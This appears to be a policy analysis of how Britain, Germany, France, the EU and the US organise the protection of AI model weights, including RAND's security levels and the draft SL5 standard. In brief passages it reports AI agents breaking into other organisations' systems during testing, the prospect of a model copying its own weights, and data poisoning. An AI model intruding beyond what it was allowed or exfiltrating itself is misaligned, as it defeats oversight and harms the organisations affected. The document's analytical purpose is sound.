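President Obama appointed a review group after the Snowden disclosures. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), recommended making the NSA purely a foreign intelligence organisation and moving most of its other work elsewhere. It also recommended that the government fully support encryption standards and not undermine them, that different people run the NSA and US Cyber Command, and that civilians be eligible to become NSA director.

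The group proposed making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency. According to the recommendation quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016), the new agency would have stayed in the Defense Department and reported to the Secretary's cyber policy staff. The plan would have ended the NSA's dual mission without moving defence to a civilian agency, though it might also have cut the defenders off from what the NSA's spies learned.

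The NSA did the reverse in a 2016 reorganisation called NSA21, which abolished the Information Assurance Directorate and combined its operations with those of the agency's spies. Curtis Dukes, the directorate's last head, assured reporters that "the mission will continue", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the plan in *The NSA Must Adapt to Survive the Digital Age* as a way to break down barriers inside the agency. emptywheel, a national security blog, objected that the NSA was committing the country to a particular approach to cybersecurity after only the intelligence committees had reviewed it, mostly in secret.

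In October 2019 the NSA set up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave companies a more visible office to deal with. But the directorate's head still reported to the NSA director, who was also responsible for spying.

### The post-quantum competition

NIST used the AES method again to choose a new hash function between 2007 and 2012. It then used the method for the harder problem of replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, both of which a large enough quantum computer could break. In 2016 NIST asked for public-key methods that would resist such a computer, and it accepted 69 entries for the first round. By June 2021 it had narrowed them to seven finalists and eight alternates. In July 2022 it selected Kyber, a method for establishing shared keys, and three methods for digital signatures.

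Public attacks eliminated many of the entries, some very late in the process. In February 2022 a researcher showed that he could break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two other researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, a few weeks after NIST had kept it for further study. Experts had been examining the idea behind SIKE for more than ten years, so a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time even when anyone is free to look for it.

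Daniel Bernstein, who had fought the export rules as a student and later wrote about Dual EC, suspected that the process was not as open as NIST had promised. In March 2022 he asked for records of the NSA's involvement, and in August he sued. His cr.yp.to blog post *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022) calls it his second lawsuit against the US government. In October 2023 he filed a follow-up request, posted on MuckRock as *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, in which he complained that NIST had produced nothing until he went to court.

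NIST said in 2020 that the NSA had reviewed a report and given "minor editorial feedback". In *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, Bernstein says the records show that the email list NIST presented as its own post-quantum team had more members from the NSA than from NIST. The agencies had scheduled meetings on the subject as early as January 2016. In February 2018 the NSA sent NIST a document praising lattices, the mathematical structures Kyber relies on. An NSA employee also supplied a sentence saying that a rival method, NewHope, was never more secure than Kyber "in a technical sense". A nearly identical sentence appeared in NIST's published explanation for dropping NewHope, and Bernstein says the argument is mathematically wrong.

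NIST denies obscuring the NSA's role. Bernstein's account comes from a plaintiff who had helped to design competing entries, and membership of an email list doesn't show who made the decisions. Nobody has found a trapdoor in Kyber, which academic and industry researchers designed in public and which has no unexplained constants like P and Q. The NSA may have given sound advice. But NIST had committed in 2014 to acknowledging the agency's contributions, and if Bernstein is right that the sentence on NewHope came from the NSA, readers of NIST's report could not have known.

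## How Britain, Germany, France and the European Union divide the work

The United States rejected the 2013 proposal to separate the NSA's defensive work from its spying. Germany had separated the two in 1991 by moving its defensive specialists out of its foreign intelligence service. France also has a defensive agency outside its intelligence services, while Britain keeps defence inside its signals-intelligence agency. In the European Union, a civilian regulator enforces a law requiring developers of the most capable models to secure them. That law applies in Germany and France, but not in Britain.

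### Britain: advice from inside GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, intercepts foreign communications. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is the part of GCHQ that helps companies and the public defend themselves. Its staff can draw on what GCHQ learns about foreign hackers, but they have to turn it into unclassified advice before most companies can use it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what models can do, is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

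Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) knows the leading developers well, but mainly through testing. It says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards so that it could look for weaknesses. That work concerns misuse of a model and does not involve inspecting the servers that hold the weights. AISI has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

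Advice on protecting weights comes mainly from the NCSC and DSIT. In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart CISA published guidelines for developing AI securely, which the NSA and the German and French agencies also endorsed. DSIT later issued a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which covers ordinary software vendors as well as frontier developers. It also commissioned Sotiropoulos, a security architect at a private company, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. The civilian ministry is therefore responsible for the code and the intelligence agency's experts advise on it, much as Congress intended for NIST and the NSA in 1987. The code is also the basis for an international standard at ETSI, a European standards body, so a foreign company can adopt it without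 dealing with GCHQ.

A baseline code for the whole software industry will not stop a foreign intelligence service. DSIT, AISI and the NCSC have a joint research programme on stronger protection, and in January 2026 they used the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) to ask companies and academics for ideas. Researchers could adapt "cross-domain" equipment, which controls what passes between a secure network and a less secure one, to handle AI workloads without slowing them too much. They could also use cryptography to limit who can copy the weights and to prove that a computer is running exactly the approved version. The programme may also look for ways to monitor the fast links between AI chips, which an intruder could use to move through a data centre and copy files.

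The three bodies also asked which of these protections would work in existing data centres, what they would cost and who would buy them, which suggests that the government is still working out what a demanding standard could require. They wanted only unclassified answers of up to five pages.

Staff also move between the civilian institute, AISI, and the intelligence agencies. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously a top AI officer at GCHQ. The Star reports that AISI shares much of its unpublished research only with certain government agencies and companies. These ties probably make it easier to exchange secrets, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell how independent the institute is.

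The voluntary code sets no penalty for developers that ignore it. The UK's *Government response on cyber security for AI* promised binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI still had no regulatory power.

Britain's best public evidence on inspections comes from the telecoms industry. Security-cleared engineers examined the source code of the Chinese company Huawei at a centre in England that Huawei paid for, and the NCSC's chief executive chaired the board that oversaw them. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. An intelligence agency can therefore inspect a private company's secrets and still publish a critical finding. But Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate because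 it wanted to keep selling to British networks.

Advice has been less effective within government. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that reviews of 58 critical government computer systems had found significant security gaps. The reviewers used a framework written by the NCSC, so departments had good advice but had not fully acted on it.

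Like the NSA, GCHQ both gathers intelligence and defends against cyberattacks. Under a procedure it published in 2018, GCHQ by default discloses any software flaw it finds, and keeps one secret only if the intelligence value outweighs the risk. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees these decisions. This gives the defensive side more influence than it might otherwise have, although the NCSC is still part of GCHQ.

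### Germany: a civilian agency with a conflicted ministry

West Germany's cipher office belonged to the BND, the foreign intelligence service. By the late 1980s, companies and ordinary government offices also needed advice on computer security. A secret service was a poor choice for this work, which involved publishing guidance and certifying products that the public had to trust. A 1990 law created the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which opened under the interior ministry in January 1991.

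Congress had responded to a similar problem in 1987 by giving NBS (later NIST) the responsibility while leaving most of the experts at the NSA. Germany moved both the responsibility and the experts to a new agency, BSI, whose first president, Otto Leiberich, had run the cipher office. BSI could therefore check technical advice for itself, which NIST often could not do.

BSI kept some ties to the security services. Its founding law let it help the police and the domestic intelligence service with cases involving computers. The interior ministry oversees all three and has to weigh their conflicting interests. Investigators may want to use an unknown flaw to read a suspect's phone, while BSI's job is to get the flaw fixed. According to a 2024 written statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, a more independent BSI would ease this conflict between public security and information security.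 Moving defence out of an intelligence agency does not end the dual mission if one minister still oversees both sides and has to choose between them.

The interior ministry's cybersecurity programme for the parliament elected in 2021, the *Cybersicherheitsagenda*, listed a more independent BSI as a goal. But in October 2022 the interior minister removed BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television programme criticised his links to a lobby group. The ministry later decided against disciplinary proceedings. In 2024 the government proposed to make the president easier to dismiss. The campaign group D64 objected in its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, *Unabhängigkeit des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI)* (2024), that this contradicted the governing parties' promise of independence. A president whom the minister can easily dismiss will find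 it harder to insist on fixing a flaw that the police want left unfixed.

In February 2026, Germany's interior ministry drafted a cybersecurity bill that would change BSI's powers and make the federal criminal police the central authority for cyber defence. The German computer scientists' society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), supported some of the changes to BSI's powers. Verfassungsblog's *Das BKA als Cyberabwehrbehörde* (2026) criticised the new police role as a shift from protecting systems to intruding into them, with little gain in security. A separate plan to amend the constitution would have strengthened BSI, but in September the government was apparently dropping it, according to Fame Systems' *German Government Drops Constitutional Change for Cybersecurity Agency BSI* (2026), which cites the German Press Agency.

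BSI writes security standards for federal offices and supervises companies that run critical infrastructure, which it can fine. It has less authority over the government than over these companies. In 2025 BSI asked the Bundestag to apply the same security law to the whole federal administration and to create a federal chief of information security within BSI, with the power to get protections put in place. It added that the federal audit court had also found an urgent need for action. BSI depends on the BND and the domestic service for secret intelligence, and works with them in a joint cyber defence centre. Germany has no rules of its own specifically for model weights.

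### France: defence under the prime minister

France's National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI), founded in 2009, is part of a secretariat that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister. ANSSI has no spying mission, and the secretariat contains no police force or intelligence service. The foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, is part of the defence ministry. The prime minister can still overrule ANSSI, but its conflicts with police or intelligence services go higher in government than in Germany before one person has to settle them.

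In its 2018 review of cyber defence, the French government defended this separation partly by arguing that companies accept help more readily from an agency that does not also attack networks. That is a reasonable argument for a developer to consider before letting officials examine its servers, but it concerns trust and does not show that the French arrangement prevents more thefts.

The separation also means ANSSI has to get secret intelligence from other services, which decide what to share. To make this easier, ANSSI meets the intelligence services and the military in a coordination centre for cyber crises. By contrast, an NCSC analyst with the right clearance can consult colleagues in the same agency.

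ANSSI has stronger formal powers than the NCSC over some private companies. Under a 2013 law, the prime minister sets binding security rules for operators the country considers vital, and ANSSI or auditors it approves can inspect them. An operator's managers can face fines of up to €150,000 for breaking the rules, which is small beside the cost of training a frontier model. The list is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes Mistral, the leading French developer. For organisations not on the list, ANSSI's 2024 recommendations on securing generative AI are only advice. France also missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting an EU directive that extends security duties to many more organisations, which delayed ANSSI's authority over them.

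### The European Union: what the Code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and equipment that house them. The Act presumes a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society. The experts expected the rules on systemic risk to cover only five to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

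Under the Code, each developer sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, along with "other expected threat actors". The Code does not name foreign intelligence services. A developer with a very capable model would find it hard to argue that it did not expect them, but the Code initially leaves that judgement to the developer. It cites RAND's report on weights as an example of useful guidance but does not require any of RAND's security levels.

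The Code is much more specific about the protections themselves. A developer must keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, and set up alerts for attempts to copy them to devices it does not manage. It must encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It must limit access to the people and software that need it, and review who and what has access at least every six months. Limiting how fast data can leave the system also helps, because a thief needs longer to copy a large file and is more likely to be caught.

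Other measures, including background checks and tests of staff integrity, deal with insiders. The Code counts the model as a possible insider that could copy its own weights, so developers must run models in isolated environments. Developers can replace any listed protection with another that achieves the same purpose, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

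The security duties last until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. They do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, since a thief would gain little that is not already free. But the developer might still lose commercial secrets.

Developers do much of the checking themselves. The Code calls for frequent simulated attacks, and for regular outside security reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate. That condition gives a confident company a reason to avoid outside reviews. By the time a developer puts the model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report that describes its Security Goal and protections and includes any outside reviews that confidentiality allows. The AI Office can question the report, but the report only describes the defences, much like the security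 plans that American agencies sent to NIST and the NSA after 1987.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

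The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the security questions were mainly about how developers prevent people or AI from stealing the model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

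In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the office's reach, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. Whether the Act covers unreleased models also matters for theft, because a developer has weights worth stealing long before it puts a model on the market.

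The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. They advised the Commission to copy AISI, which recruits directly from the leading developers, hires quickly and pays far more than is usual in government. The Star reports that AISI pays up to £145,000 below senior level, and that many of its staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. Britain has attracted specialists but, unlike the EU, has not given them any power to enforce rules.

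The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can help. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But ENISA is a civilian body too, and the EU has no intelligence service that intercepts communications. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Office depends on them for secret warnings about who is trying to steal weights and how.

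American secrecy law could also limit what the AI Office learns. The Code lets developers remove information from their reports where national security laws require it. If the NSA gave a developer classified details of a Chinese operation against its servers, the developer might have to withhold them from the office. In that case, the office would have to judge whether the defences were adequate without knowing about the attack.

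## What protecting weights from states requires, 2023 to 2026

The security levels that the European Code cites but does not impose come from RAND's 2024 study, and most people who discuss protecting weights now use them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at frontier developers and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers by skill and resources, listed the ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then worked out what a developer would need to stop each kind of attacker.

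### Attackers, routes and levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor; software updates within a month |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | No direct reading of the weights; two independent layers of defence |
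| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; about 100 security staff; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network; armed guards; eight layers |

RAND's catalogue lists 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as a stolen password or outdated software. Others include bribery, an armed break-in and reading the faint radio signals that computers give off. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The catalogue also includes weaknesses deliberately planted in encryption, and it cites a study of Dual EC, the random number generator that NIST accepted from the NSA.

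The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight routes got the lowest score for criminals and lesser attackers but a higher score for states. A developer that prepares only for criminals may leave all eight open.

Experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Published cases can't settle the disagreement. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

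This is a good reason to give an intelligence agency some part in setting a standard, but a weaker reason to let it write all of it, since RAND produced a detailed benchmark from interviews and public sources. Knowledge of attacks also does not guarantee good defence. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

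Experts also argued about one of RAND's main ideas, which is to slow theft by limiting how much data a server can send out. The weights of a frontier model fill a terabyte or more, while most answers to users are short. RAND gives the example of a research server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A thief might accept a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller. Copying a tenth of the model would still take more than 28 years.

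Supporters thought such limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while opponents thought they would badly obstruct it without stopping thieves. The limits fail if someone has left another copy of the weights on a less secure server, so a developer first has to know where all its copies are.

### The SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of what SL5 would involve. Its writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that draws on about 100 specialists from AI companies, data centres and government. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

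The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. Inside that network, the weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", which run only software the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Programmers could not write and run code there interactively. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, although the draft does not yet give a figure. Each enclave must fit in one building, and staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Developers might have to stop spreading training runs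 across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an unresolved problem.

The buildings would resemble the rooms where governments handle secret intelligence. They would have no windows except where safety codes require them, and people would enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Metal shielding would block radio signals from the equipment. The racks holding the most sensitive computers would need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

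Chips are harder, because a developer can't add most of the necessary features after buying them. The draft requires AI chips that block the computer they are attached to from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send to one another and resist physical tampering. This extends "confidential computing", in which data stays encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of these protections, but Nvidia does not claim they resist physical attack. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities in AI security, confidential computing came fourth for importance and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

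The company would also have to check its suppliers, and their suppliers, for counterfeit or altered parts, in some cases by X-raying components. It would treat outside data as another kind of supply and screen it in a separate area, because an attacker can plant text that changes how a model behaves after training. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening is not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

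Most of the draft adapts existing government documents. Its framework is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, and its supplier rules come from another NIST publication. NIST also sets the test for the encryption devices that connect separate sites. The NSA's "Rule of Two" is why the draft puts two such devices, from different manufacturers, on every connection. The shielding specifications also come from the NSA, and the rules for secure rooms come from the Director of National Intelligence.

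A private group could therefore take the NSA's technical guidelines and decide which ones suited its own purpose, which is much of what Congress told NBS to do in 1987. For two of the NSA specifications, the draft links to copies on private websites that archive government papers. But a published specification can be old, and a developer can't learn from it which attacks a foreign service is using this year. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. That should show which requirements are practical, though not whether they would stop a real intelligence service.

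### Who can supply each protection

The controls require different things from government, and a company can implement many of them alone if it is willing to pay for them and work more slowly.

| Protection | The company | A civilian standards body | An agency with secret intelligence or clearance powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network and output limits | Builds and runs them | Sets measurable limits and ways to test them | Warns of new ways to get data out |
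| Shielded rooms | Builds and guards them | Adapts the rules to AI data centres | Knows current eavesdropping methods; can accredit rooms |
| Chips and suppliers | Sets contract terms and inspects parts | Publishes methods for checking suppliers | Warns of suppliers that a foreign service has compromised |
| Links between sites | Buys two makes of encryption device | Certifies commercial devices | Provides devices reserved for government and its contractors |
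| Staff | Interviews and monitors them | Defines common levels of vetting | Searches government records and identifies foreign agents |
| Simulated attacks | Hires outside testers | Defines what a good test includes | Supplies testers who know current state methods |

The last column contains less than "national security" suggests, and the NSA could not provide all of it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a separate part of the Pentagon, carries out most federal background investigations, and the FBI looks for foreign spies inside the United States. The NSA would mainly share what it knows about foreign hacking and supply encryption equipment that it has approved for classified information.

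Most of this help also requires no power over the company. An agency can warn a developer about a supplier, or lend it a team of testers, while someone else writes the rules. Accreditation is the exception. Government officials normally approve a room before anyone can use it for secret intelligence, but under the SL5 draft the company's chief security officer would do so. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A security chief who works for the company may find it hard to declare an expensive new data centre unfit for use. An outside inspector would be better placed to do so, and could be a civilian with suitable clearances and training.

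### Catching a recruited insider

RAND points out that a recruiter need not reveal who he works for. A foreign intelligence officer who wants help from an engineer who maintains a developer's training software could meet him at a conference and introduce himself as a consultant. If the engineer thinks AI is advancing too fast, the officer could claim to represent people who want to slow it down. The officer might first ask for something that seems harmless, then threaten to report the engineer for doing it.

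At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It also recommends training employees to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that others had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.

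The engineer could use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, and changing that software would require a second person's approval. Automated monitoring would look for unusual transfers. The company might also leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, with an alarm that went off if anyone opened it. A company can do all of this itself, and it could well catch a careless thief, but the company would not learn from these measures who the consultant was.

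At SL4, RAND bases its programme for people with direct access on the US military's programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. The company would monitor these people more closely and sometimes test their integrity. It would also hide some of its monitoring systems from most employees. Changes to the software guarding the weights would wait at least 24 hours so that several people could examine them. RAND also suggests support from counterintelligence agencies "if possible".

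For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers by how sensitive their access is. An engineer in the highest tier would fill in a private version of Standard Form 86, the questionnaire for federal security clearances. Investigators would interview him and his references, and the company would rescreen him every 13 months. He would have to tell the company about his travel and any foreign contacts. Any operation on the weights would require two people, at least one from the top tier.

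These rules give the engineer several chances to mention the consultant, but he can lie. The company can check his answers only against records that private firms may lawfully use, and state privacy laws may limit how closely it can watch him. Thiergart and colleagues conclude that companies may need government involvement to vet staff adequately against this kind of threat, through classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

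A counterintelligence agency might already know that the consultant works for a foreign service. A timely warning could then stop the operation before the engineer broke any rules. No standard can replace that information, although the agency might withhold it to protect a source or continue an investigation.

Government vetting also misses spies. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen did severe damage from inside the FBI. Even with government vetting, a developer would need controls that work when a trusted person turns out to be a spy, such as the two-person rule and the limit on outgoing data. A civilian body can write and inspect both.

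### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online analysis, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop criminals, but *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers most of these companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. RAND's later study of how to protect research ideas, which found 44 ways to steal them, says most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures at the lower levels. These are estimates because companies do not publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

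In May 2025, when Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable model, it said the measures included early limits on outgoing data but were not required to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic was then aiming below SL3 in that respect.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had delayed training its next model, partly to improve security. Delaying training in a competitive market is better evidence of concern than a general promise to take security seriously, but it does not show what security level the company has reached.

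RAND counts one leak of a leading model so far, and arguably two. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone soon posted them online. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked. Both leaks came from people outside the company who had been given access, not from a state raid on a data centre, so stronger security at headquarters would not have prevented them.

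There have also been intrusions that did not reach the weights, as far as anyone has reported. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. It treats a more recent group of incidents at Anthropic, including a reported breach, as more worrying.

Attackers have become more capable. In its 2024 scale, RAND assumed that mainly states have a large supply of "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the software's makers. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, reports that AI agents can now find new flaws without human help. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting weaknesses. Criminals with such a model might manage attacks that RAND expected only from states. Defenders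 can use the same models to find flaws first, but a developer that was safe from criminals in 2024 may no longer be.

### Institutions and proposals before June 2026

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. It brought together the NSA's existing work on AI security. In April 2024 the centre, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advised organisations to keep weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of their networks. The advice was public, voluntary and mainly for organisations running models that someone else had developed.

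The Biden administration gave the compulsory part to a civilian department, Commerce. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed it to require developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. Commerce also set up the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, inside NIST. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models, which included a section on theft. But its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August were about testing, as was the TRAINS Taskforce it formed with the NSA and other agencies in November. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the reporting rules.

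Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 again divided the work, asking the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to create technical standards for high-security AI data centres. This makes it easy for each body to wait for the others. In 2026, IAPS was still urging the White House to speed up such standards.

In June 2025 members of the House committee on competition with China introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. It would have the NSA, through its AI Security Center, write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft. The playbook would identify weaknesses at developers and data centres and suggest defences. The NSA would also identify any level of security that would require substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government environment. The playbook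 would share the NSA's knowledge with developers but give the agency no power over them, so they could ignore it.

Others wanted the government to run such a project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that start-ups could not keep their secrets from China and predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AI as capable as humans across most tasks, mainly to win a race with China.

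A government-controlled project could combine clearances, guarded sites and intelligence warnings. It would also largely settle which agency was in charge. If the project's computers counted as national security systems, the NSA Director would already have authority over their security under NSD-42. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a project on this scale would alarm rival states and might provoke them to sabotage it. The project would also require the government to take over, or compete with, companies that employ most of the relevant experts.

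Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, made a narrower proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wanted a national programme to develop the hardware, software, facilities and methods of vetting staff that Security Level 5 (SL5) requires. Companies would keep their models, and the country would have the option of SL5 if it became strategically important. The programme addresses a problem Gekker and colleagues also identify, which is that some protections cost more than any single company can justify commercially.

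In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered who should enforce security rules, studying seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sketching several for AI. The strictest would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. The institute would inspect developers of high-risk models, have government teams try to break in, and suspend the operations of companies that failed to comply. A milder version would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, and another would leave certification to an industry consortium.

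Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest regime to give the best protection against states, at the greatest cost to companies. They put a civilian department in charge of that regime, even though it is partly meant to stop states. Their fourth option relies on cooperation instead of compulsory rules, and includes giving developers wider access to government vetting and break-in tests.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide the work in a similar way. They focus mainly on attackers who secretly alter a model, but many of the defences are the same. They propose that intelligence agencies supply teams to test developers' security, that NIST write voluntary frameworks, and that the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing warnings. None of these proposals had given any agency the power to make a developer secure its weights by June 2026, when NSPM-11 again relied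 on companies' willingness to cooperate.

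## The June 2026 orders and the dispute over the NSA's role

The White House turned its attention to frontier models in 2026 mainly because of what hackers might do with them. In April Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could look for weaknesses before it became widely available. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about the financial system. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that he thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly, and that the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what.

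Commerce was also involved, because CAISI already tested models. Uren (2026) reports in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that Cairncross proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence in early May. Around the same time, CAISI took down the web page announcing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, reportedly because of "sensitivity" at the White House. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should help assess models but not take sole responsibility for it, since the NSA knows little about chemical and biological weapons. His argument is about testing and has little bearing on who should protect weights.

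### The draft that Trump would not sign

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May alongside AI executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had phoned the president and warned that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026).

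The draft and the signed order are nearly identical. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft, which let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also listed the director of NIST among the officials to consult, while the signed order lists the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. That change added a cabinet member to the consultation but gave the Commerce Department no decision to make.

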